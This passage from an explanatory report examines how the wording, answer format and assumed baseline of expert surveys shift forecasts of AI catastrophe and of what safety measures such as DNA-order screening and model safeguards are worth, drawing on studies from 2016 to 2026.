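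Imas and colleagues think separate prediction did well because it put forecasters in the workers' position of knowing only one rate. They expect joint prediction to be more accurate when the people affected know about the alternatives. DNA suppliers would certainly notice a new law, and so would an attacker who had been planning to order from them. Part of the law's effect also doesn't depend on how anyone sees the alternatives, since screening software detects a dangerous sequence whether or not the customer remembers a time without screening. So the study doesn't establish that experts overvalue safety measures by a factor of three.

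Imas and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Forecasters may carry the contrast between two pay rates over into their forecasts of the results, or they may use the answer scale differently when they have two forecasts to place on it. If the second explanation is right, the error could appear in any survey with two scenarios, however well informed the suppliers and attackers are.

Separate prediction needs many more people, which is a serious practical drawback. In the follow-up survey on AI and epidemics that Parry and colleagues describe, the middle half of the forecasts spanned a factor of 200. Suppose experts' estimates follow a bell curve of that width on a logarithmic scale. Two groups of 30 experts answering the same question would then often differ by a factor of two or three by chance. To reliably detect that a law halves the risk, a survey would need about 500 experts in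 each group, and there may not be a thousand qualified people in the world.

When the same expert answers for both scenarios (joint prediction), most of the variation between experts cancels out, because someone who gives a high risk in one tends to give a high risk in the other. Joint prediction is therefore hard to avoid for rare catastrophes. It probably biases the results towards finding that the measure matters, and a larger panel would not reduce that bias.

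### Sliders, units and examples

Researchers who collect forecasts must also decide how people enter them. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, asked 106 researchers, students and practitioners to predict the results of three trials then under way. The trials tested home visits to encourage HIV testing in Mozambique, a training programme for teachers of entrepreneurship in Rwanda, and gifts of cash, assets and nutritional support to poor households in Burkina Faso.

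Results in such different units are comparable only on a common scale, so the study expressed them in *standard deviations*, a measure of how much an outcome varies from one person to another. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a tenth of that ordinary variation. DellaVigna and colleagues registered four comparisons in advance and assigned each forecaster at random to one version of each:

| What varied | First version | Average forecast | Second version | Average forecast |
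|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size in a worked example | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Units of the answer | Original units | 0.16 | Standard deviations | 0.17 |
| Way of answering | Typed number | 0.16 | Slider | 0.17 |
| Range of the slider | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.12 | −1.0 to 1.0 | 0.21 |

Three of the four choices made no detectable difference. The result for units is mildly reassuring for anyone who must ask for risk estimates on an unfamiliar scale, but these forecasters used standard deviations in their work and could see the outcome's average and spread.

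The wider slider did raise the average forecast, by three quarters. Forecasts were higher throughout the distribution, and only one person using the narrow slider chose its maximum of 0.5, so the difference did not arise simply because the narrow slider cut off high answers. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that people may infer from the range what effects the researchers consider plausible, or that their answers may shift towards the end of the scale.

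The slider also seems to have affected how much forecasters thought additions to a programme would help. Those with the narrow slider predicted that cash alone would raise food consumption by 0.15 standard deviations, and predicted the same increase for cash with assets and nutritional support, implying that the additions would have no additional effect. Those with the wide slider predicted 0.22 and 0.28, a difference of 0.06. Only 70 people used sliders, and not all of them forecast this trial, so the contrast may be due to chance. A survey about how much model safeguards would add to DNA screening could still have the same problem.

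Nobody knew the results of the three trials when DellaVigna and colleagues published their study, so we can't tell from the study which slider gave better forecasts. They advise researchers to use the same range in studies whose forecasts will be compared. For a rare catastrophe, ranges of 0% to 10% and 0% to 0.1% could both seem reasonable, and having experts type their answers avoids having to choose between them.

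Otis (2022), in *Local forecasts of development interventions*, later registered an experiment on how accurately people forecast the results of trials. The original plan would have provided part of the missing evidence. It had four conditions, in which forecasters answered with a slider or by typing, and were either paid for accuracy or not. Before the experiment began, Otis dropped the comparison between answer formats and kept only the one between payment and no payment.

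### Forecasters who expected too much

Some changes to a survey don't matter, even though they seem as if they should. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023) asked 280 academics, graduate students and research staff in the United States and Pakistan to forecast the results of a trial in the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. Members of the provincial assembly recorded phone messages to their constituents, who could answer a question by pressing keys. The trial measured whether the calls changed people's opinion of the politician and the government, and made them more likely to hold the politician to account.

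| | Average forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the politician | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Opinion of the government | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Holding the politician to account | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Answered the phone | 49% | 73% |
| Answered the question, among those who picked up | 51% | 24% |

The first three rows are effects in standard deviations. Ahrenshop and colleagues call the forecasters unrealistically optimistic, and the forecasts were several times too high. But the forecasts were also small, and the average error was about 0.06 standard deviations. The wider slider in the other study raised forecasts by more than that, 0.09. If the choice of slider can change a forecast by more than the typical expert's error, a researcher can't learn much about experts' optimism from a single survey format.

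Half the forecasters estimated how many people would respond to the calls before they estimated the calls' effect, and the other half estimated the effect first. Ahrenshop and colleagues expected that estimating participation first would lower the predicted effect, by reminding forecasters that many constituents would not take part. But the predicted effect was 0.009 standard deviations higher in that group, a difference that could be due to chance.

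This is good evidence against the fall they had expected. It is weaker evidence that order makes no difference, because the average forecast was only about 0.065 and the data are compatible with anything from a tiny decrease to an increase of around a third. Changing the order is also a milder intervention than adding an alternative, because thinking about participation first reminds forecasters of something relevant, whereas seeing a second pay rate gives them a contrast to explain.

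A pilot of the same programme had found no clear benefit. Before forecasting the effect, half the participants read that a pilot had taken place, but nobody saw its results before making a first forecast. Reading about the pilot made no difference to the forecasts. This comparison shows only that mentioning a pilot did not make participants more optimistic, so it is not evidence that they ignored bad news.

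Forecasters who had seen the pilot's results expected the share of constituents who answered the phone to be 5 percentage points lower, and the share who answered the question to be 8 points lower. Their forecasts were less accurate for answering the phone but more accurate for answering the question. These forecasters had also answered their own questions in a different order, so the pilot's results may not explain the whole difference.

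After seeing the pilot, forecasters who said they knew the research area did not lower their forecast of the share of people who would answer the question, while those who said they didn't know it lowered theirs by 16 points. Ahrenshop and colleagues see this as experts clinging to their beliefs. More charitably, the specialists might have known that a failed pilot is weak evidence of who will press the keys, since a call can reach everybody without changing anyone's mind. But they still expected 53% to answer, more than twice the true figure, and the non-specialists who had seen the pilot came closer.

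### People who have lived in one of the two futures

Outside experts may struggle because they have experienced neither scenario, whereas participants in a trial have lived through one and know their own circumstances well. In *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2016) asked people who had entered Nigeria's YouWiN! business plan competition what would have happened to them if they had got the opposite result. Winners had received an average of $50,000. The competition drew almost 24,000 applications in its first year and gave the top 6,000 applicants a four-day business planning course (McKenzie, 2015).

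McKenzie asked each person how likely they would be to be running a firm, and how many employees and what monthly sales they would have. Because the study compared winners and losers in an experiment, the winners' average result shows roughly what the losers would have achieved on average with the money, and the losers' average shows roughly what the winners would have achieved without it. Nobody can check the answer for any one person.

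The losers judged fairly accurately how much winning would have improved their chance of running a firm, but they greatly overestimated how much it would have helped their firm grow. McKenzie cautions that the first judgment may have been easy, because nearly all the winners ran a firm, which left little room to guess too high. The winners overestimated both effects.

Both groups thus overestimated the value of the prize. The losers, who had experienced the future without it, imagined too bright a future with it, while the winners imagined too bleak a future without it. The same could happen with a safety measure. An official who has run a screening scheme for years might be too gloomy about the world without it, and a campaigner who has spent years asking for one might be too hopeful about the world with it.

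The entrepreneurs' answers also could not show which kinds of participant gained most from winning, so they would have been little help to a funder deciding where money would do the most good.

Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, found a similar result in an American job training programme. Participants' opinions of how much it had helped them were unrelated to the effects measured in a randomised trial. Their opinions were related to how much service they had received, how well they were doing, and how much their situation had improved since they joined. People often join when they are out of work, and many would have found a job anyway, so improvement since joining is a poor measure of the programme's effect. This looks like another case of attribute substitution, in which participants judged the programme's effect by how much their situation had changed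 since joining.

In a trial of business support and cash grants aimed at youth unemployment in Africa, however, the economist Pamela Jakiela and her coauthors found that participants had remarkably accurate beliefs about how the programmes affected what kind of work people did. Similarly, the losers in McKenzie's study were right only about whether they would be running a firm. People may be better at judging what kind of work they would have done than how well they would have done at it, although two studies are limited evidence. Estimating a mitigation value requires the second kind of judgment, because it involves the size of an effect.

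### Scoring forecasts that no trial can check

No trial can measure how a screening law affects the risk of an epidemic, so it is hard to reward experts for accuracy or let them learn from their mistakes. *Reciprocal scoring* replaces the missing result with the judgement of other skilled forecasters. As Karger and colleagues describe it, the organisers randomly divide forecasters with excellent records into separate teams and score each team on how closely it predicts the median of the other team's answers. The teams learn their scores within days, even if the question is about 2050.

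The method works if each team believes that the other is trying to find the truth, because the best way to predict the answer of careful people studying the same question is to study it carefully oneself. But two teams can also get full marks by writing the same number without studying the question. They could agree on a number in secret, or each could write a number such as 1% because it expects the other to do so without thinking. Karger and colleagues therefore want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical, so that honest effort is the only strategy left.

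A 2021 study by Karger and others found that, on questions with a checkable outcome, forecasters who predicted one another's forecasts were often as accurate as forecasters who predicted the outcome itself. The study also applied the method to policies against COVID-19, where it could test whether the two groups agreed on what a policy would do, but not whether they were right.

Karger and colleagues' 2022 proposal extends the method to measures against catastrophic risks. Each team would estimate the effect of every measure, explain its estimates and predict those of the other team. The tournament would succeed if the teams ranked the measures in the same order. Otherwise, the teams could read each other's explanations and try again.

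The proposal includes a check for one way that wording can distort estimates. Suppose a society spends $10 billion a year on watching for asteroids. The organisers could describe this either as an existing programme that might end or as one of several new ways to spend $10 billion. The programme would save the same number of lives under either description, so a team that values it more highly as an existing programme is letting a preference for the status quo affect what should be a factual estimate.

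Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share a misconception, and that this danger is greater for policies than for ordinary forecasts, where events eventually reveal the mistake. If Imas and colleagues had divided the joint forecasters in their pay experiment into two teams and scored each against the other, both teams would have predicted that higher pay adds around eight links. They would have scored well because they agreed closely, even though both were wrong by a factor of three. A risk-mitigation tournament would also use joint prediction, since it would ask the same team for the risk with and without each measure.

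Misreadings of the question are worse still, because the scoring rewards forecasters for going along with them. In the earlier example, a law reduces the yearly risk by 0.5 percentage points compared with no new laws, but by only 0.2 compared with current trends. If the survey means the first baseline but most forecasters on both teams assume the second, the median will be near 0.2. A forecaster who understands the question and can see that the others have misread it will then score best by also answering 0.2.

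To check the teams' factual beliefs, Karger and colleagues want them to work from explanations that have already improved forecasts of real events, and to compare their estimates separately for each way the future might develop. This should expose many mistaken beliefs about attackers or laboratories, but it would be less likely to expose a misread scenario, since both teams have read the same words. The organisers could instead give each team a different description of the same two futures. Agreement would then be better evidence because the teams had read different wordings, and disagreement would at least show that the wording needed attention.

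## Surveys of AI experts and the wording of the baseline future

Most large surveys of AI experts ask when machines will reach some level of ability, or how likely AI is to cause a disaster, without mentioning a safety measure. Each expert is left to assume whatever laws and precautions seem likely. The answers still help in valuing safety measures, because they show how experts picture the baseline scenario and how much risk they see in it.

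### All tasks and all occupations

Much of the evidence on wording comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Random subsets of the researchers received different versions of some questions. The forecasts are now three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since, but the differences between answers to these versions are still informative.

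In one version, researchers estimated when machines working without human help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In another, they estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The instructions in both versions were to consider what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116, 69 years later, for all occupations.

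The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. But surveys in 2016 and 2022 had also put the date for occupations more than sixty years later.

Part of the gap could come from a difference in what the questions specified. Only the version about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the other group was free to allow for a war or an economic collapse. The combined forecast for occupations reached 10% in 2037. The forecast for tasks reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it was probably around 30% in 2037. But for this alone to explain the difference between 30% and 10%, the occupations group must have given science at most a one-in-three chance of avoiding major disruption over fourteen years.

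Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. Before the question about all occupations, researchers had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of surgeons may make full automation seem further off. Some researchers may also have answered about adoption despite the instruction, or thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations.

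The choice of word also affected how fast opinion seemed to change. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of every question about timing. Half the researchers estimated the probability that machines would reach the milestone by certain future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The others estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked about 20 years and "20 years" when asked about 50%.

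Respondents put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every task within 34 years when the survey gave them years and asked for probabilities, and within 17 years when it gave them probabilities and asked for years. Both versions described the same machines, so the gap comes from the wording alone. Earlier surveys had found a gap in the same direction. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

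Counted from 2023, the two forecast dates are 2057 and 2040. A safety standard that took effect in 2050 would come seven years before such machines under the first forecast and ten years after them under the second.

Comparisons over time are safer if the wording stays the same. In 2022 the combined forecast for the same milestone was 37 years. Both 2023 answers were shorter, so the researchers do seem to have brought their forecasts forward.

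### Questions about extinction

In another part of the survey, each researcher saw one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit:

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
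| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

AI advances could cause extinction without anyone losing control of AI, for example if people used a system they fully controlled to build a weapon. Respondents should therefore give a lower probability on the question about loss of control than on the broader question, but the median was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. The difference in means is also larger than chance would readily explain. This pattern resembles the result from Istanbul, where forecasters gave a higher probability to a diplomatic break when the scenario included an invasion that would explain it.

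Adding the 100-year limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. The researchers may have expected nearly all of the risk to fall within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit. If they ignored it, their 5% estimate is not a reliable basis for valuing a measure over a particular period.

Most of the researchers had also divided 100% among the possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They had to assume that such machines will exist, and the worst category could include disasters short of extinction. Both features should raise the estimate for that category. Its median was again 5%, but its mean was only 9%, well below the means in the table. Support theory offers a plausible explanation, since listing good outcomes alongside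 bad ones should give the good ones more weight.

Some wording changes made no detectable difference. Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 researchers how much priority society should give AI safety research. One version of the question included work on bias in AI models among the examples of such research, but the answers were almost the same across versions.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers to imagine that only half as much of some input, such as funding or researcher effort, had been available over the past decade, and to estimate how much AI progress would have been lost. An expert who estimates the value of a limit on computing power has to make much the same kind of estimate about the future. Far more respondents answered 0% (no progress lost) or 100% (all progress lost) than Grace and colleagues expected. They suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, even though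 it concerned the recent history of their own field.

Grace and colleagues conclude from their own survey that if small changes in wording move the answers this much, even the average of many answers is not an accurate guide. They think their respondents' quantitative training might prevent a shift as large as the one the public showed between percentages and "1 in X", but they did not test this.

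### Surveys since 2023

Later surveys have mostly changed the wording, the sample and the date at the same time. The extinction question without a time limit has become a standard item, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed it to 241 AI models. The organisers of a Harvard event adapted it for their audience, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

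The organisers had added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to picture a different baseline, in which nobody restrains AI. But the audience had also chosen to attend, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the 34-point gap is due to that word.

The definition of the harm can matter just as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views in between. The 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk in a "business-as-usual" scenario and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These estimates use a much lower threshold of harm than the median of 5% for extinction. According to *New paper prioritizing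 risks from AI*, a summary of the study, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would count as catastrophic, so a severe enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. Like "current trends continue", "business as usual" also leaves unclear whether experts should assume new rules.

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, without naming any dangers. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that existential threats are not their main concern. This is compatible with the 2023 survey, in which 86% of respondents said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about false information, which is already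 spreading. Answers to an open question show which concerns come to mind, but they do not provide a baseline risk from which to subtract the effect of mitigation.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier AI (the most capable models). In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what speed of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and only 35% chose a slower speed, while 38% chose a faster one.

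Opinion may well have shifted in three years, but the questions also differed in two ways that could each change a researcher's answer. The 2023 question was about AI as a whole rather than its frontier, and respondents had to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. Researchers who favour a slowdown may also disagree about how much risk it would remove. One might expect it to prevent a catastrophe, while another might just want more time for schools and employers to adjust.

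### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

A survey can describe the future itself, so that respondents have less to imagine. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a panel that does this. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP and has collected forecasts since mid-2025 from computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public. The panel had 339 experts at the time of the first report.

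The panel's scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the *slow* scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, resolve most customer complaints and write short stories, but it rarely solves difficult scientific problems. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, but more slowly than most people. *Introducing LEAP* summarises the *rapid* scenario as one in which AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. A *moderate* scenario lies between them.

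The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI can do the work about as reliably as a professional and at no greater cost. Specifying capability rather than use removes the ambiguity between feasibility and adoption that may have affected the 2023 survey, but respondents still have to remember the distinction while reading several paragraphs on topics such as robots and novels.

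In their first report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would best match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of slow progress, which they described as a plateau close to current abilities. Both the choice of scenarios and the word "chance" soon caused problems.

### The dispute over the slow scenario

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow (2025) argued that the slow scenario was mislabelled because it described something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Anyone who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario to choose. The worry was *anchoring*, in which something people read first pulls their answers towards it. Respondents who see so much progress labelled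 "slow" may conclude that it is the least they could sensibly expect. Yarrow would have made the lowest scenario one in which AI barely improves.

Murphy replied on the forum that the survey asked which scenario would best match reality, so a future with even less progress would count as slow. He thought the panel's experts could understand this, and said that other questions covered the extremes. He added that a fuller set of scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

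Readers of the same text disagreed about whether it described the present or a revolution. This is a problem for any survey that uses the scenario as a baseline, because two experts who give the same risk under "slow progress" may be imagining different worlds. The report's summary of the scenario as a plateau fits the present much better than a revolution.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that if experts had found the slow scenario wildly ambitious, they would have expected it to be the closest match to reality and given it far more than the 28% they did. This is reasonable evidence that most of them did not share Yarrow's view of the scenario. It is weaker evidence against anchoring, since an anchor works by making the scenario seem modest. Yarrow answered that only a second version of the question could show how much the first had influenced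 people. As an example, Yarrow mentioned the 69-year gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations, which nobody could have inferred from the answers about tasks alone.

AI progress has since made the slow scenario look less ambitious. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the evaluation group METR reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. The panel's median expert had forecast that this task length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. In an earlier wave, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's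 problems soon after the survey closed.

These results show that a scenario can go out of date, though they do not settle whether the label "slow" influenced anyone in 2025. A text that described several years of modest progress when the panel began may later describe a world in which progress suddenly stops, and experts might give that world a different risk. Murphy said the team had tried versions that described what AI could already do, which would have helped with this, but that every addition made the survey more burdensome.

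### A share that became a probability

Yarrow's other, simpler objection led to a correction. Panelists were asked to estimate what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress made by then, not how probable each scenario was.

Those numbers can differ a lot. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability of 20%, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it does not. The average share the expert should expect is

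0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%

But the most likely share is 10%, because rapid progress probably won't happen. Experts with the same belief could therefore reasonably answer 20%, 26% or 10%, depending on how they understood the question. One of the panel's forecasters admitted on the forum that they had misread it as a question about how likely each scenario was to get the most votes.

In December 2025 the institute corrected the report, which now says that experts expect, on average, that 23% of panelists will say the rapid scenario fits best. Murphy defended asking about the panel's later judgement, pointing out that it lets the institute reward accurate answers to a question that otherwise has no agreed answer. But the correction could change only the description of the results, and nobody knows how many respondents had answered a question about probability instead.

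A later question avoided this confusion. In April and May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The answer is a probability however one reads the question, though it still depends partly on how the panel will judge.

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance, and expected it in 2050 if it happened at all. The institute's definition of AGI left out physical work and allowed AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, so it was much easier to meet than the 2023 survey's "every task better and more cheaply". Yet the 2050 date was later than the 2023 survey's forecast of 2047. The two surveys used different kinds of experts and question formats, so their dates may be weak evidence of which milestone is harder.

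The institute gets better evidence of changing views by repeating a question word for word. In 2025 and again in 2026, it asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-point scale of technologies. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Murphy also told Yarrow that the panel included tests of framing and of the way it collects answers, and that the institute would share more about them. The institute's published highlights from the spring 2026 waves include no results from these tests. The tests matter because the institute now uses the slow and rapid scenarios as baselines for estimates of catastrophe.

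### The risk of catastrophe in each scenario

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the risk of an AI-related catastrophe in which over a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people today, dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under slow and rapid progress. The last two columns show what an invented measure would be worth if it halved the risk:

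| Catastrophe by | Risk, slow progress | Risk, rapid progress | Value of halving it, slow | Value of halving it, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.04 points | 0.5 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 1 point | 5 points |

Under rapid progress, the same relative effect is worth five times as much by 2050 or 2100 and more than twelve times as much by 2030. A campaigner and a sceptic who agree on how well the measure works could still publish these different values by choosing different scenarios.

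A measure may not have the same relative effect in both scenarios. Panelists wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. A testing regime that takes years to set up could halve the risk under slow progress but do much less under rapid progress. If it cut the risk under rapid progress by only 10%, the reduction by 2100 would be one percentage point in both scenarios.

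The 10% and 2% figures are conditional forecasts, so the eight-point difference between them is not necessarily the risk that slowing AI would remove. Progress might be slow because a war had destroyed chip factories, or because governments had agreed on strict controls, and either would affect the risk of catastrophe in other ways. The institute acknowledges that the scenarios only partly identify the added risk from rapid progress. The report also suggests that the same people judged both scenarios side by side. If so, the contrast may have widened the gap, as it did in the experiments on pay rates.

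The scenarios describe how capable AI becomes, but estimating the value of a safety measure also requires a baseline for policy. The median expert in Wave 9 gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts who estimate the risk of catastrophe will therefore often already factor in such a restriction. Suppose the risk is 6% without restrictions and 4% with them, and each future is equally likely. An expert who averages over both will report 5%. Subtracting 4% from that suggests that restrictions reduce the risk by one percentage point, when they reduce it by two.

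What counts as a restriction also depends on the wording. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as a restriction under the institute's criteria because Anthropic had already released the models.

The choice of scenario matters less for some harms. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. A measure that prevented a quarter of the losses would save $11.5 billion under slow progress and $17.5 billion, about 1.5 times as much, under rapid progress. The median expert gave a 62% chance, without specifying a scenario, of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. A report that called such an event a "catastrophe"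 would have a baseline many times higher than the 1% and 5% in the table.

Reporting relative reductions does not always solve the problem. The median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI under rapid progress, but only about 30% under slow progress. A measure that halved the risk from AI and did not affect other risks would remove roughly a third of the total risk in the rapid scenario and 15% in the slow one.

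Instead of choosing one scenario, a funder could average a measure's value across the scenarios, weighting each by its probability. If halving the risk by 2100 is worth one point under slow progress and five under rapid progress, then moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid adds 0.4 points to the measure's value. The panel's 28% and 23% are forecasts of how panelists will vote, not the scenario probabilities this calculation needs.

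## Expert estimates of what particular AI safety measures would achieve

A few studies have asked experts to estimate the risk of a harm both with and without a set of safety measures. Most of these studies describe the measures in only a sentence or two, so readers have to assume many of the details before they can interpret the difference between the two estimates as the value of the mitigation.

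### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

The 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues, which supplied a definition of an epidemic in the first section, comes closest to valuing particular measures. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel consisted of 22 superforecasters and 46 experts, 27 of whom knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They estimated the risk that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated it on the assumption that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus, and again after adding safety measures to that scenario. The median expert answered:

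| Scenario | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, plus model safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Someone summarising these results could correctly write any of the following:

- The measures lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points (1.25 − 0.4).
- They remove 68% of the risk (0.85 ÷ 1.25).
- They remove about 89% of the risk added to the unconditional forecast (0.85 ÷ 0.95).
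- Even with the measures, the risk is a third higher than the unconditional forecast (0.4 ÷ 0.3).

The institute's key findings describe the measures as "coming close to negating the risk increase from AI capabilities", which is closest to the 89% version. This wording treats 0.3% as the risk if AI has not reached this level, but 0.3% is the unconditional forecast, which also allows for futures in which it has.

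Comparing 0.4% with 0.3% is the most misleading, because it makes the measures look useless or even harmful. The two figures assume different AI systems, so the difference between them combines the risk the AI adds with the reduction from the measures.

If AI has already reached this level, 0.85 points is the natural figure to use. A funder deciding beforehand has to allow for the chance that AI won't reach it in time, and most of the experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. For an expert whose answers match the three medians and who gives AI a 10% chance of getting there in time for 2028, futures with the capability contribute 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 points to the measures' value. To be consistent, this expert must put the risk in all other futures at about 0.19%, since 0.1 × 1.25% + 0.9 × 0.19% is roughly 0.3%. Removing all of that risk would add only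 0.175 points. The measures' value for 2028 therefore lies between 0.085 and 0.26 points, or about a tenth to a third of the 0.85-point figure.

The true value is probably above the bottom of that range, because screening DNA orders also catches attackers who never consult an AI, though the three medians don't show how many.

The unconditional forecast of 0.3% also became outdated quickly. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Anyone who still accepted the 1.5% estimate should then have moved their unconditional forecast towards it, which would have changed every comparison with 0.3%.

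The follow-up survey by Parry and colleagues gives some support for the 1.25%. Its median forecaster estimated a 1.3% risk if half of the participants in a future trial completed the three core laboratory tasks. Most of those forecasters thought that success in the tasks was closely tied to the ability to make influenza virus, so the two conditions are similar. The match is weak evidence, though, because the word "half" may have partly shaped the answers to both questions.

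### Which measures the 0.4% refers to

The Forecasting Research Institute has described the measures behind the 0.4% in three ways. In its key findings, it lists AI companies "implementing anti-jailbreaking measures" (preventing users from getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and a legal requirement for DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Later in the same summary, it adds that frontier models must be "proprietary (closed weights)", so that nobody outside the company can download and alter them, and that "major economies" must require the screening. In the abstract, it mentions only "LLM safeguards and mandatory nucleic acid screening".

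A closed-weights rule would stop companies from publishing their most capable models, and many of them would fight it. The rule may also account for much of the benefit, because better filters on a company's own service don't stop someone who has downloaded an equally capable model and removed its safeguards. A legislator who read only the key findings could credit all 0.85 points to filters and a screening law, pass only those two measures, and get much less benefit.

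The date of the AI capability also has two versions. One chart in the summary shows the risk in 2028 if AI achieved certain test results in the first quarter of 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's blog post about the survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the caption to the same chart reads "if the evaluation were performed" in that quarter. A test performed in early 2026 could reveal an ability that attackers had already been using for a year.

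Because the measures overlap, nobody can divide the 0.85 points between them. The combined figure is consistent with a screening law alone achieving anything from none of the 0.85 points to all of them.

The condition behind the 1.25% estimate specifies what AI enables people to do but not which policies are in force, and an expert might well assume that some governments would respond by requiring screening. Suppose an expert saw a 30% chance that all the measures would be in force anyway and averaged this into the answer. The risk without the measures would then be 1.61%, because 0.3 × 0.4% + 0.7 × 1.61% is 1.25%, and the measures would reduce the risk by 1.21 percentage points instead of 0.85. In general, the reduction is 0.85 ÷ (1 − p) points, where p is the chance that the measures would be in force anyway. Because the White House issued its screening policy in November 2026, a new panel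 would probably assume a higher p than the original one did.

Righetti handles this better by estimating the risk "absent further mitigations", which assumes that existing protections stay in place and no new ones are added. Under that assumption, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker or very small group causing an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI becomes a good enough laboratory and planning coach. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the estimate put the rise at 0.1% to 0.6%.

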